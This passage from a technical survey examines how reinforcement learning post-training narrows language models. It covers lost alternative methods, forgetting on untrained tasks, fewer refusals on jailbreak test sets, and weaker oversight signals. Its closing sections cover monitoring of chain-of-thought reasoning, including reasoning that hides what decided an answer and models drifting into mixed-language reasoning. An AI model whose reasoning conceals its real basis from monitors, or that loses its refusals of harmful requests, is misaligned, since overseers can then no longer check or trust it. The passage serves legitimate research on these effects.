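On MATH500, power sampling raised the Qwen model's accuracy by 25 points, but low temperature alone accounted for 19 of them. The widest margin over GRPO, 60 points on HumanEval, is a weak comparison because that GRPO run made Phi worse at programming and hardly better at mathematics. (Phi-3.5-mini is also an instruction-tuned model, so it isn't a base model in the usual sense.)

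On MATH500, power sampling from the Qwen model beat GRPO on pass@k at every k above 1 and matched the base model at large k. Its single-try accuracy came close to GRPO's, and it avoided GRPO's drop below the base model over many tries.

Power sampling can still lose alternative methods, which pass@k doesn't count. Suppose four correct answers have probabilities of 30%, 10%, 5% and 5%, and fifty different errors have 1% each. Raising these probabilities to the fourth power and rescaling them to total 100% gives the most common correct answer 98.6% and almost eliminates the errors. If the errors are instead a single mistake with a probability of 50%, that mistake gets 88%. Narrowing may be milder in practice, because real methods can be worded in many ways and ten rewrites only approximate the target distribution.

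The accuracy gains may not extend to harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) applied the same procedure to the Qwen3-4B base model on competition problems. On 30 problems from AIME 2025, power sampling scored 13.8%, compared with 9.6% for ordinary sampling and 13.3% for greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. On 90 problems from earlier years, power sampling and ordinary sampling both scored 10.0%, and greedy decoding scored 11.1%. Power sampling also raised the share of responses without a final answer from 12% to 22%.

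Karan and Du estimate that their procedure generates 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling for answers averaging 679 tokens. The multiplier grows with length, so a 10,000-token answer with the same block size would require about 130 times as many. A developer does GRPO training once, whereas this extra computation is repeated for every answer. *Power-SMC* (2026) reports comparable accuracy at 7 to 40 times the speed. In *Sample Where You Struggle*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) save computation by rewriting mainly where the base model is uncertain.

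Power sampling suggests that much of GRPO's gain on MATH500 was already available in the base model. It can't show whether a GRPO-trained model still contains the answers missing from its outputs, because the sampler isn't run on that model.

### Arguing the side that training disfavoured

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, test whether a model trained to favour one view can still take the other when asked. Each question describes an everyday decision with two reasonable actions, one for each side of one of six cultural values, such as individualism versus collectivism. For each value, they used only about 220 to 250 questions to train two copies of a model, one toward each side.

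On new questions, they measured which action the model chooses by default, whether it follows an instruction to answer from either side, and whether it recognises which action matches a described side. For the last two measures, a question counts as correct only if the model gets both sides right. They then trained the one-sided models on recognition questions alone. The table gives averages over the 12 copies of Llama-3.1 trained with SFT.

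| | Original model | After one-sided training | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Recognises both sides | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Follows both sides on request | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |

On most questions where the models failed to follow an instruction, they had also failed the recognition test. Dierking and colleagues therefore argue that models mostly can't tell which answer fits the other side, and that refusal explains only a small share of the failures. They don't claim to have proved that losing this ability causes the other failures.

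Another explanation is that the models may have learned to pick the trained side's action whatever the question was. Random guessing would pass both halves of the recognition test about 25% of the time, so a score of 11% looks more like a fixed habit than ignorance. The written answers also support this explanation. The researchers removed the two options and asked for an answer from the opposing side, and a language model rated how well the replies followed that instruction on a scale from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral. The score fell from 6.28 to 5.12, so on average the models still argued for the opposing side, though less firmly, even though they almost never chose it in multiple choice.

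Recognition training raised the written score to 6.63, even though it included no written answers or instructions to take a side. Scores on both multiple-choice tests passed 90% after a few updates, which suggests the ability was still largely intact. But the recognition and instruction prompts have similar wording, so the model may have transferred a habit from one to the other. The retrained models also did better than the original on both tests, which means the training taught them something new. About 13% of their written answers were malformed and didn't count toward the score.

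The overshoot was larger in a second experiment, which replaced the cultural values with survey questions on which American political groups disagree. The original model could follow both groups on 46% of these questions. One-sided training reduced that to 31%, and recognition training raised it to 66%, but it is impossible to tell how much of that gain was recovery and how much was new learning.

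The same pattern appeared with other training methods. With DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, models could still follow both sides on more than 80% of questions when the penalty coefficient was 2, but on fewer than 25% when it was 0.05. In the RLHF runs with the weakest penalty, a reward model trained on a 75/25 split of preferences shifted the default about as far as one trained on unanimous preferences. These runs calculated the update exactly over two options, so they omit the sampling effects of ordinary reinforcement learning.

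The experiment shows that pressure toward one view can damage a model's ability to express another, but it can't establish how often this happens in commercial training. It is deliberately one-sided, and Dierking and colleagues don't claim that it represents deployed models, whose training combines many aims.

### Paying for more than one answer

Developers can also change the reward to encourage variety during training, for example with a best-of-k objective, which rewards a group of k answers if at least one is right. Suppose the evidence leaves two possible answers, X and Y, and X is right in 60% of such cases. Under the usual reward, the best policy always answers X. With k = 2, the best policy answers X 60% of the time and Y 40%. This raises the chance that at least one of two samples is right from 60% to 76%, but lowers the chance that a single reply is right from 60% to 52%. The weighting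 that Yuan and colleagues derived from pass@k had a similar tradeoff on OlympiadBench.

Best-of-k does not protect alternative methods in this way, because a model that always factorises and never uses the quadratic formula already gets the full reward for every k.

The reward has to depend on the method if the model is to keep using the formula. Suppose correct answers that use the same method share one point, and a group of eight contains six factorisations, one use of the formula and one error. The formula earns 1, each factorisation earns 1/6, and the average is 0.25. Because 1/6 is below the average, the update makes factorising less likely, even though it was right every time. If the model often makes mistakes with the formula, the added variety will lower its accuracy.

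Dierking and colleagues propose a reward of this general kind for opinions. The developer sets a target share q for each perspective, and training adds a penalty with weight λ for departing from it. If ordinary RLHF would give a perspective the share p, its share at the optimum is proportional to

$$p^{\,1-a}\,q^{\,a},\qquad a=\frac{\lambda}{\beta+\lambda}.$$

If p is 99% for one view and 1% for the other, the target is even, and λ equals β, the shares become about 91% and 9%. In two preliminary tests, the method increased the reward for one value while moving the balance on another closer to its target. It requires a second language model to judge which stance each reply takes.

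*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) adds mode tokens to the model's input so that different tokens can produce different kinds of answer. *PRISM* (2026) also adds a sampling control for the kind of answer, and reports that this keeps samples varied during reinforcement learning on mathematics and code.

In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write several answers in one reply, rewarding it for each correct answer and for making the answers distinct. They trained Qwen3-8B on three tasks: DDXPlus, which asks which diagnoses fit a patient's symptoms; HotpotQA, with some of the evidence removed; and MBPP, which asks for short programs. The ordinary models in the table learned to give one answer. Puri and colleagues tested them by sampling several times and by prompting them for several answers at once.

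| Task | Model and prompt | Correct answers per set | Tokens per set | First-answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDXPlus | Ordinary, separate samples | 0.62 | 1,191 | 50% |
| DDXPlus | Ordinary, asked for several | 0.67 | 695 | 42% |
| DDXPlus | Trained on several | 0.79 | 677 | 42% |
| HotpotQA | Ordinary, separate samples | 0.17 | 1,466 | 19% |
| HotpotQA | Ordinary, asked for several | 0.23 | 551 | 17% |
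| HotpotQA | Trained on several | 0.27 | 544 | 19% |
| MBPP | Ordinary, separate samples | 0.98 | 512 | 29% |
| MBPP | Ordinary, asked for several | 0.95 | 695 | 35% |
| MBPP | Trained on several | 1.35 | 235 | 49% |

(The paper's formula defines the score for correct answers as a share, but the MBPP values exceed 1. Comparisons within a task are safer than comparisons between tasks.)

On the medical task, the prompt alone raised the score from 0.62 to 0.67, and training raised it to 0.79. The prompt alone also lowered first-answer accuracy by eight points, so the loss seems to come from answering with a list rather than from the new reward. This may be a good tradeoff for a doctor who wants three possibilities to investigate, but it isn't for a patient who reads only the first line.

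The programming result's apparent gain on every measure is relative to a weak baseline. Even the untrained model got 34% of its first answers right when asked for several, compared with 29% for the ordinary trained model when its answers were sampled separately.

All of these models started from the same checkpoint, so the experiment tests whether the loss can be prevented, not whether it can be reversed. The untrained model scored only 0.31 on the medical task when asked for several answers, so most of the final score of 0.79 came from training.

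### Tags that preserve the variety of pretraining

The remedy that takes the most compute starts in pretraining. Springer and colleagues had a language model label each passage of the pretraining text with short tags for features such as topic, setting and characters. They then pretrained models to write the tags before the passage. During SFT, the example responses also carried tags, but the training loss ignored nearly all of them. The model therefore learned how to answer given a topic and setting, while how often it chose each topic and setting stayed close to what it had learned in pretraining. When it answers a user, it writes its own tags before the reply.

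The method uses no rewards, and Springer and colleagues compared it only with SFT. They measured the entropy of eight features of stories that began "Once upon a time", including the main character's name, the place and the genre. In their largest models, with 2.5 billion parameters, average entropy was 8.56 for the ordinary base model, 6.88 after standard SFT and 8.30 with the tags, which closed about 85% of the gap between standard SFT and the base model. Average accuracy on nine standard benchmarks was 62.3% with the tags and 62.4% with standard SFT, and GSM8K scores were also within about a point of each other.

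The method depends on both the annotated pretraining and the tags that the model writes for itself. When the 2.5-billion-parameter model answered without writing tags, entropy fell back to 7.01. A 1-billion-parameter model that was trained on the tags only during SFT reached 7.06, compared with 6.64 for standard SFT and 7.67 for the full method. A developer with a finished model can therefore get only part of the benefit without pretraining again. Labelling the pretraining text also takes computing power, and because Springer and colleagues kept the total number of tokens fixed, the tags replaced some ordinary text.

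### Does one repair protect other capacities?

The results after recognition training are the most direct evidence that restoring a capacity may not change a model's default behavior. The models followed either side on request 95% of the time, yet still chose the trained side by default on 90% of questions. Users who know to ask for the other view can get it, but others will seldom see it.

The rewards suggest the same limit. Dierking and colleagues prove that their target for perspectives leaves the mix of replies within each perspective exactly as it would be under RLHF. If RLHF makes every argument for a wealth tax start with the same example, the target won't change that. Puri and colleagues' reward for correct answers doesn't depend on stated confidence, so they had to add a separate penalty for miscalibration. With that penalty, the model found about as many correct diagnoses as without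 it (0.77 against 0.79) and, by their account, became better calibrated.

Earlier remedies also target specific losses. RLCR doesn't reward abstaining, training on unanswerable problems doesn't reward accurate confidence, and MARA's reward rescaling addresses neither.

Closely related abilities sometimes improve together. For example, multiple-choice recognition training restored written arguments. It is less clear whether a repair for stories would help with mathematics. Tags for topic and setting don't distinguish a solution by factorising from one that uses the quadratic formula. Springer and colleagues suggest that tags for the proof strategy or key idea might, but leave that experiment to future work.

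## Effects on tasks outside the training set

Reinforcement learning rewards a model only for its responses to the training prompts. When those are all mathematics problems, the reward doesn't depend on how the model summarises a letter or replies to someone planning a burglary. Training can still change how the model does these things, because it uses the same parameters for every prompt. The change depends on what the model could do before training and on how much each update affects its responses to other prompts. Researchers call an improvement on an untrained task "transfer" and a loss "forgetting".

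In an early comparison, first released in 2023, Kirk and colleagues trained models with RLHF and with SFT on summarisation and instruction following. The RLHF models did better on inputs unlike their training data, and their advantage grew as the inputs became less familiar. They also lost variety in their outputs, as mentioned earlier, so a model can handle new tasks better while having fewer ways of doing each one.

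### Less forgetting than imitation

The best evidence that reinforcement learning preserves old abilities comes from experiments comparing it with SFT on the same new task. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained many copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on each of three tasks: mathematics, chemistry questions and using software tools. They trained some copies with SFT and others with GRPO, under different settings, and tested them on six unrelated benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, instruction following and coding.

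Among copies that had learned the new task equally well, those trained with GRPO kept more of their old accuracy. Their scores on the old benchmarks hardly changed as they improved on the new task. The SFT copies lost accuracy on the old benchmarks with all three new tasks, most sharply with mathematics, where even small gains came with large losses. A robot-control model that learned to pick up a can showed the same pattern in tests of opening and closing drawers. None of the GRPO runs had a KL penalty, so that can't explain the difference.

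Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, found similar results in four Llama and Qwen models. They trained each model on one of three tasks: instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or Countdown puzzles. They tested it on the other two, on the MATH problems and on two sets of safety prompts. The SFT examples came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The table shows changes in percentage points for the two larger models. "Elsewhere" is the average over the five tasks the model didn't train on.

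| Model and new task | SFT, new task | SFT, elsewhere | GRPO, new task | GRPO, elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, IFEval | +25.2 | −27.8 | +18.4 | −3.4 |
| Llama 8B, MMLU | +11.1 | −38.5 | +14.6 | +0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | +25.5 | −36.4 | +60.4 | +0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, IFEval | +24.2 | −5.6 | +17.0 | −0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, MMLU | +9.4 | −14.6 | +8.4 | −0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | +10.4 | −29.2 | +29.2 | +0.3 |

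SFT improved instruction following more than GRPO did, which may explain some of the extra forgetting SFT caused in that case. On Countdown, though, GRPO gained more than twice as much as SFT, with no average loss on other tasks.

SFT may have suppressed some abilities rather than erased them. The Llama model's win rate in a test of general conversation fell from 41.6% to zero after SFT on Countdown, but was 42.0% after GRPO. A score of zero suggests that the SFT model had stopped answering conversationally, perhaps because it treated every prompt like a number puzzle. Chen and colleagues cite Kotha and colleagues (2024), who found that a carefully chosen prompt can bring back abilities that a model seems to have forgotten.

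### Training on the model's own answers

Both teams tried to find out which of the differences between GRPO and SFT affects forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry questions. Two trained the model on answers it had just written, and two on answers from elsewhere. In each pair, one method also made wrong answers less likely, while the other used only correct answers. The model forgot little with either method that used its own answers, and making wrong answers less likely had no clear effect on forgetting.

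Chen and colleagues reached the same conclusion by removing parts of GRPO. Models trained without its KL penalty forgot roughly as little as models trained with it, except for Llama models trained on instruction following. Models trained with REINFORCE, an older algorithm that doesn't compare an answer with others in its group, learned less than those trained with GRPO but usually forgot almost as little.

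A plausible reason is that an imitated answer contains a lot of text that doesn't affect whether it is correct. If the example begins "Let's break this down" and the model would have begun "First", SFT makes the unfamiliar opening more likely along with the solution. An answer the model wrote itself already uses wording the model is likely to produce, so training on it changes the model less.

To prevent forgetting, the answers also have to come from a recent version of the model. Chen and colleagues had each original model answer the training prompts, kept the correct answers and used them for two epochs of SFT. The smallest Llama model still lost 35 points on other tasks when it trained on MMLU this way, compared with 0.3 points under GRPO. When Qwen models instead wrote new answers at the start of every epoch, SFT caused little or no forgetting, and the models learned the new task about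 as well as with ordinary SFT. This takes less computation than reinforcement learning, which needs new answers at every update.

Uemura and Suzuki (2026), in *Learning without Overwriting*, analyse a related method, self-distillation, in which the model learns to match what it would have written if given a hint. In their theoretical model, each update changes only the reasoning steps that the hint mentions, while SFT changes every step along the example and can overwrite steps that earlier tasks need. Forgetting in their analysis also depends on how much of the model's existing behaviour an update changes, though they don't study rewards.

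### Distance from the starting model

Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a single quantity that predicts forgetting under any training method. The best predictor they found was the forward KL divergence from the original model to the trained one, measured on prompts from the new task. Developers can measure this during training without testing the model on old tasks.

One experiment measured forgetting in a small image classifier that had learned to recognise digits and clothing. The classifier was then retrained only to tell even digits from odd ones, and any even label was accepted for an even digit, so many labelings were correct. Forward KL divergence, which measures how far the classifier's outputs had shifted from the original, accounted for 96% of the variation in how much it forgot about clothing. Measures of how far its parameters had moved accounted for 34% to 58%. Supervised fine-tuning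 on the correct labeling that required the smallest KL shift caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning therefore forgets less because its training data keep the model close to where it started, not because the method itself protects against forgetting.

The relationship between KL shift and forgetting is weaker in language models. Shenfeld and colleagues report that KL accounts for 71% of the variation in forgetting. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 across their smaller models, so a straight-line fit would account for about 27% of the variation. In one comparison, the model with the smaller KL shift forgot more. GRPO had the smallest shifts and the smallest losses, but KL didn't reliably predict which of the two kinds of SFT would forget more.

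### Forgetting less is not forgetting nothing

Even in these experiments, reinforcement learning sometimes lowered performance on other tasks. Llama 8B lost an average of 3.4 points on those tasks when it learned instruction following with GRPO, and 7.7 with REINFORCE. Chen and colleagues also ran a simulation in which one bell curve represented old knowledge and another the new task. When the simulated policy had two peaks, the objective representing reinforcement learning moved one to the new task and left the old one nearly intact. When the new task was much further away, the old peak was disrupted too. When the policy had only one peak, this objective caused slightly more forgetting than the one representing SFT.

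Average accuracy can also stay level when a model gets worse at some tasks and better at others, and it doesn't show whether the model uses fewer methods on each task. A more recent experiment measured both kinds of loss.

### The same mathematics problems, two different models

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's instruction-tuned Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. They tested both models on 14 benchmarks outside mathematics, eight of which appear in the table.

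| Benchmark | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming contests (CodeContests) | 21.0 | 23.6 | 24.4 | 21.0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| Common sense about time (MC-TACO) | 50.0 | 63.5 | 76.5 | 68.1 |
| Using software tools (ToolUse) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
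| Questions in a conversation (CoQA) | 11.8 | 53.6 | 52.3 | 78.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |
| Spotting false answers (HaluEval) | 35.8 | 29.1 | 61.2 | 60.2 |

Qwen got worse on six of the 14 benchmarks and Gemma on ten. On eight of the 14, the two models' scores moved in opposite directions. Cheng and colleagues give no margins of error for these scores, so the smallest changes mean little, but others are too large to dismiss.

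Averaging the benchmark scores would hide nearly all of these losses. Gemma's average over the 14 benchmarks rose by 0.9 points, mostly because of one large gain on CoQA, so the measure in *Retaining by Doing* would show no forgetting. Qwen's average rose by 3.4 points even though its score on one safety benchmark fell by more than eight points.

Longer training may explain part of the disagreement with the earlier studies. Cheng and colleagues sampled about 1.6 million answers per run, while Chen, Razin and colleagues sampled around 100,000 to 130,000. The studies also used different models and benchmarks, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training length.

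Some of the changes reflect how a model formats its reply more than what it knows. In one ToolUse example, the original Qwen model made a single correct request for facts about axolotls. The trained model made the same request, then invented further interaction and repeated the call, which the grader marked wrong. CoQA compares the words of a reply with a reference answer, so Qwen's starting score of 11.8 may come from poorly formed replies, and training may have improved their form more than the model's understanding. But in a HaluEval example, the trained model's judgement does seem worse. The background text gave the dates of *Arthur's Magazine* as 1844–1846, yet the trained model accepted the claim that *First for Women* came earlier, which the original model had rejected.

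Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training raised its CodeContests score to 30.2, but its ToolUse and IFEval scores fell slightly further than with mathematics alone. Cheng and colleagues also fitted curves to the model's progress over the first 200 training steps and used them to predict the next 150. The predictions were good for mathematics but less reliable for coding and planning.

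### Fewer methods, some of them unfamiliar

Cheng and colleagues also counted the strategies that Qwen used before and after the mathematics training. They took 240 questions from mathematics, science and programming benchmarks, drew 16 replies to each question from each version of Qwen, and had another language model group the replies by main idea. Searching through every case and deriving a formula counted as different strategies, but the same derivation in different notation did not.

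The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.38 to 0.78 for the drop. The largest decreases were on programming questions, which the training didn't include. One required finding the smallest difference between two numbers that are at least a given distance apart in a list. The original model used binary search (which repeatedly halves a sorted list) in eight replies, compared every pair in six, and sorted the positions in two. All 16 replies from the trained model used binary search.

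The count includes strategies from wrong and unfinished replies, so part of the drop may come from losing methods that never worked. Comparing strategies only among correct replies, as Karouzos and colleagues did for the variety of answers, would separate that from the loss of working methods.

At the same time, 12.7% of the trained model's replies used a strategy that didn't appear in the original model's 16 replies to the same question. On another programming question, all 16 original replies compared pairs of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's replies used binary search. The original model may also use binary search occasionally, since 16 replies can easily miss a rare strategy.

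The 12.7% also needs a baseline, because a second batch of replies from the original model would contain some strategies missing from the first. If a quarter of the original model's replies were spread evenly over five rare strategies, about 11% of the second batch would use a strategy missing from the first. Cheng and colleagues don't report this comparison, so the figure doesn't show how much the training widened the model's choice of strategies.

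### How a preference spreads to a new task

To explain why the same training helps on one task and hurts on another, Cheng and colleagues model a reply as two steps. The model first chooses a strategy and then carries it out. Each training problem supports the strategies that work on it, and how far this support carries over to a new problem x′ depends on an overlap c(x′, x_i), which measures how similarly the network represents the two problems. The total support for strategy z on the new problem is

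$$\text{support}(z)=\sum_{i\,:\,z\text{ works on }x_i} c(x',x_i).$$

According to their theorem, after full training with a very small KL penalty, only the strategies with the highest support remain on the new problem, and they keep their original proportions to one another.

Suppose that, before training, a model would use strategies A, B and C on a new task 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. Training favours A and C equally, so B disappears and its probability is divided between them in proportion to their original shares. A rises to 50/70, or about 71%, and C to 20/70, or about 29%. If the model always carries out a working strategy correctly, its success rate on the new task depends only on which strategies work there.

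| What works on the new task | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Only A | 50% | 71% |
| Only B | 30% | 0% |
| Only C | 20% | 29% |
| B and C | 50% | 29% |

Every row has the same starting model and training. The new task doesn't affect which strategies the model keeps, because the reward didn't measure performance on it.

During training, the effect is more gradual. With one training problem and an overlap of 0.5, training that quadruples the odds of A over B on the training problem doubles those odds on the new task. With an overlap of zero, the choice of strategy on the new task doesn't change.

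The theorem also gives a reason why SFT would forget more. When A and C both solve the training problems, a right-or-wrong reward reinforces both, but SFT on example answers that all use A reinforces only A. Success on a new task that needs C then falls from 20% to zero.

But C's survival in this example depends on A and C having exactly equal support, which is unlikely over thousands of real problems. If A's total were higher by 0.1 and β were 0.02, C would end up with about 0.3% instead of 29%. A small difference in reward has the same exponential effect on a training prompt.

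The protection also fails without a KL penalty. According to Cheng and colleagues, the policy then collapses to the working strategies that were most likely at the start. This is hard to reconcile with a proof in *RL's Razor* that, under certain conditions, training without a penalty ends at the always-correct policy closest to the starting model. That policy is Dymetman's filtered model, if the network can represent it. The GX-Chen and Countdown experiments suggest that real training often ends at a different policy.

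Cheng and colleagues assume fixed representations and training problems that don't interfere with one another, and they don't measure the overlaps inside Qwen or Gemma. Their theorem therefore could explain the mixed results, but developers can't yet use it to predict which untrained tasks a model will get worse at.

### New problems solved, old solutions lost

Reinforcement learning can widen coverage on a task outside the training set, although coverage often falls on mathematics benchmarks. In BoxNet, a model must plan how to move coloured boxes to their targets. After training on mathematics alone, Qwen's pass@1 on this task rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. With programming problems added to the training, pass@1024 reached 67%.

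Gemma's pass@1024 on BoxNet also rose, from 16% to 30%, even though its pass@1 fell from 9.1% to 7.3%. The trained model solved 14 more of the 100 problems at least once, which added 1,011 correct answers, but it gave 2,819 fewer correct answers on the 16 problems that the original model could already solve. In one of the newly solved problems, the blue box has to make an intermediate move before all three boxes can reach their targets. The original model never succeeded in 1,024 tries, and the trained model succeeded in 749. In one failed plan that Cheng and colleagues examined, the original model moved only the red box.

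The original model had no successes in 1,024 tries, so its success rate was very probably below 0.3%. Training raised the rate to 73% without rewarding any plans. Most users would never have got the full plan from the original model, whether it was a rare output of that model or a new combination of familiar steps.

One programming problem asks for the sum of the differences between all pairs in a list of up to 100,000 numbers. The original Qwen model solved it in 375 of 1,024 tries, and one of its correct programs sorted the list first. After training on mathematics and programming, the model failed all 1,024 tries because every program ran too slowly. Its single-try accuracy on CodeContests rose from 19.7% to 31.6% over the same training.

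Before training, the model wrote a working program about one time in three, too often for the solution to have been a lucky find. After training, it almost never wrote one. Cheng and colleagues don't report asking the trained model for a faster method, so it may still be able to produce the efficient solution if asked.

### Refusals after training on harmless problems

A mathematics reward doesn't measure whether a model refuses to help with a crime. Cheng and colleagues tested refusals on two sets of safety prompts. WildJailbreak contains requests disguised to get past a model's refusals, and WildGuardTest covers a broader range. A separate moderation model, WildGuard, judged the replies. The table gives the refusal accuracy scores.

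| Model | WildJailbreak | WildGuardTest |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, original | 29.4% | 74.0% |
| Qwen, reinforcement learning on mathematics | 21.0% | 66.3% |
| Qwen, reinforcement learning on mathematics and code | 24.7% | 70.6% |
| Qwen, SFT on mathematics | 3.9% | 24.5% |
| Gemma, original | 27.3% | 77.1% |
| Gemma, reinforcement learning on mathematics | 25.6% | 75.9% |
| Gemma, SFT on mathematics | 6.2% | 48.9% |

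Reinforcement learning lowered every score, by about eight points for Qwen when it trained on mathematics alone and by less than two for Gemma. The smaller changes may be noise. Gemma's refusals may have been more firmly established because, unlike Qwen, it had already been post-trained as an assistant, but the models differ in too many other ways to be sure.

SFT did far more damage on both sets, although the test conditions may exaggerate it. Cheng and colleagues ran the SFT models with reasoning switched on and a limit of 4,096 tokens per reply, so a model still reasoning at the limit would have had no chance to refuse. The SFT models' scores of zero on HaluEval also seem to have a cause other than lost knowledge, because the answers are yes or no and guessing should be right about half the time.

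*Retaining by Doing* gives more reassuring but indirect evidence. It used the same two safety sets, and in five of the six runs in the earlier table, GRPO's average change on untrained tasks was within half a point of zero. The safety sets are two of the five tasks in that average, and the paper doesn't report their scores separately. A five-point fall on one of them and a one-point gain on each of the other four tasks would average to a loss of 0.2 points.

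The evidence on safety ranges from no detectable average change to a clear loss in one model. The studies don't show how serious the extra failures were, or whether instructing Qwen to refuse harmful requests would have restored its refusals. They also don't report refusals of harmless requests separately, so a developer couldn't tell from these scores whether a model had become more willing to help with both harmful and harmless requests.

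A developer could add some harmful requests to the mathematics problems and reward the model for refusing them. When Shi and colleagues added unanswerable problems and rewarded abstention, the model also abstained on factual questions, but its accuracy fell somewhat. Training on too many refusals might similarly lead a model to refuse harmless requests, so a test of this approach would need both harmful and harmless requests.

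## What people who oversee models lose

A hospital that lets patients ask a language model questions needs ways to notice bad answers without checking every reply. Staff could ask the model how confident it is, but training on a right-or-wrong reward can leave a model reporting certainty about every answer. They could also ask the same question several times and look for disagreement, read the model's written reasoning, or test the model on a large batch of questions before patients use it. Narrowing affects these checks differently and may improve some of them.

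### Disagreement between repeated answers

If a model names the same year for a battle ten times in a row, the year is probably right, but if it names six different years, at least five of them are wrong. Semantic entropy measures this kind of disagreement. The overseer draws several answers to a question, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and calculates the entropy of the groups' shares. A second model can form the groups by judging whether two answers imply each other, so that "in 1815" and "the year was 1815" count as the same answer. The semantic entropy is zero if all ten answers agree, and 0.61 nats if seven give one year and three give another.

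The score is zero whether the ten matching answers are right or wrong. On questions where every sample agrees, it therefore can't separate correct answers from errors, and its AUROC is 0.5 by construction. (Majority voting adds little to a narrowed model's accuracy for much the same reason.)

In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) found that ten answers from an aligned (post-trained) model formed a single group on 40% of the 790 questions in TruthfulQA. Liu also used 200 of the questions to compare models at different stages of training.

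| Model | Questions with a single group | Average groups in ten answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 1.0% | 9.26 |
| Qwen3-14B, aligned | 28.5% | 3.58 |
| Mistral 7B, base | 0.0% | 9.28 |
| Mistral 7B, after SFT | 1.5% | 8.63 |
| Mistral 7B, after SFT and DPO | 4.0% | 8.01 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.0% | 9.46 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after Tülu 3's SFT | 0.0% | 9.02 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after Tülu 3's SFT, DPO and RLVR | 0.5% | 9.31 |

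There is only weak evidence for Liu's claim that DPO is the main cause of the effect. In the Mistral series, the rise from 1.5% to 4.0% is a difference of five questions out of 200, and SFT and DPO each removed about 0.6 groups per question. Qwen3-14B changed much more, but Liu couldn't trace the change to a training stage because no SFT-only checkpoint is public. The Tülu 3 recipe, which includes reinforcement learning, left only one question out of 200 with a single group.

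The 40% figure also depends heavily on how Liu groups the answers. The main method compares wording, matching two answers if they share enough two-character sequences. By that method, 28.5% of the 200 questions had all their answers in a single group. When Liu had a model judge meaning instead, the share was between 6% and 9%. A method based on embeddings gave a higher share, 79% of the full set. Raising the limit on answers from 40 tokens to 200 lowered the share by wording from 32% to 8% on 50 questions. The base model's share stayed near zero at every length, so post-training does seem to make answers more alike, but how much is uncertain.

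More disagreement between samples wouldn't necessarily help an overseer. If a base model's ten answers form nine groups on nearly every question, semantic entropy is high for right and wrong answers alike. Even on the TruthfulQA questions where the aligned model's answers did differ, semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.572, so agreement between samples explains only part of its poor performance on this benchmark.

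A single answer can still carry some information about whether it is right. On the single-group questions, the average entropy of the answer's tokens had an AUROC of 0.603. On GSM8K's word problems, keeping only the half of the answers with the lowest token entropy raised accuracy from 84.4% to 93.2%. Keeping the shortest half raised it to 96.0%, but answer length did not help on TruthfulQA.

Liu's study is a preprint by one independent researcher, and most of it concerns post-training as a whole. The closest evidence on reinforcement learning itself comes from Wu and colleagues, who found that answer-level entropy fell in ProRL, but their comparison doesn't show whether the model's remaining errors became harder to spot.

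Overseers could also ask a different model the same question, but this check is weaker if both models make the same mistakes. Jiang and colleagues found that different companies' models give similar replies, but they studied open-ended requests, where similar replies don't necessarily mean shared errors.

### Reasoning in mixed languages

Reasoning models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A person, or a second model acting as a monitor, can read it for mistakes or signs of cheating. If training checks only whether the final answer is right, it doesn't reward the model for keeping its working readable.

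DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with reinforcement learning directly from a base model. In its 2025 report, the company described R1-Zero's reasoning as hard to read and prone to mixing languages. For the later R1 model, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. It found that this reward slightly lowered performance but kept it because people prefer readable reasoning.

The formula for the optimum shows how a small advantage could cause such a change. Suppose a model reasons in English 95% of the time and mixes English and Chinese the other 5%. Mixed reasoning reaches the right answer 70% of the time and English reasoning 60%, and we assume training can't change those rates. The difference then works like a reward gap of 0.1. At β = 0.02, the best policy would mix languages 89% of the time.

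The model in this example drifts away from English because nothing in the reward requires it to keep using English. It also narrows, since it ends up using one style most of the time. Narrowing can make reasoning easier or harder to read, depending on which style becomes dominant. If English had been slightly more successful here, the same training would have made the reasoning easier to read.

### Monitoring reasoning during training

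Reasoning in plain English can still leave out what decided the answer. To test for this, researchers add a hint to a question and check whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning that the hint influenced the answer. A common score multiplies the share of influenced answers that the monitor catches by the share of uninfluenced answers that it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, while one that flags every answer scores zero because it clears none.

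In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) tracked this score while training two small models with GRPO. Both models had already learned by imitation to reason at length, and the reward depended only on correct answers and format. The table gives the average change for the two models on science, code and general questions. The last column compares the later score with the best score from the first 300 steps.

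| Training problems | Best gain in steps 0–300 | Further change in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| All types combined | +0.15 | +0.09 |
| Code | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Mathematics | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | +0.06 | 0.00 |

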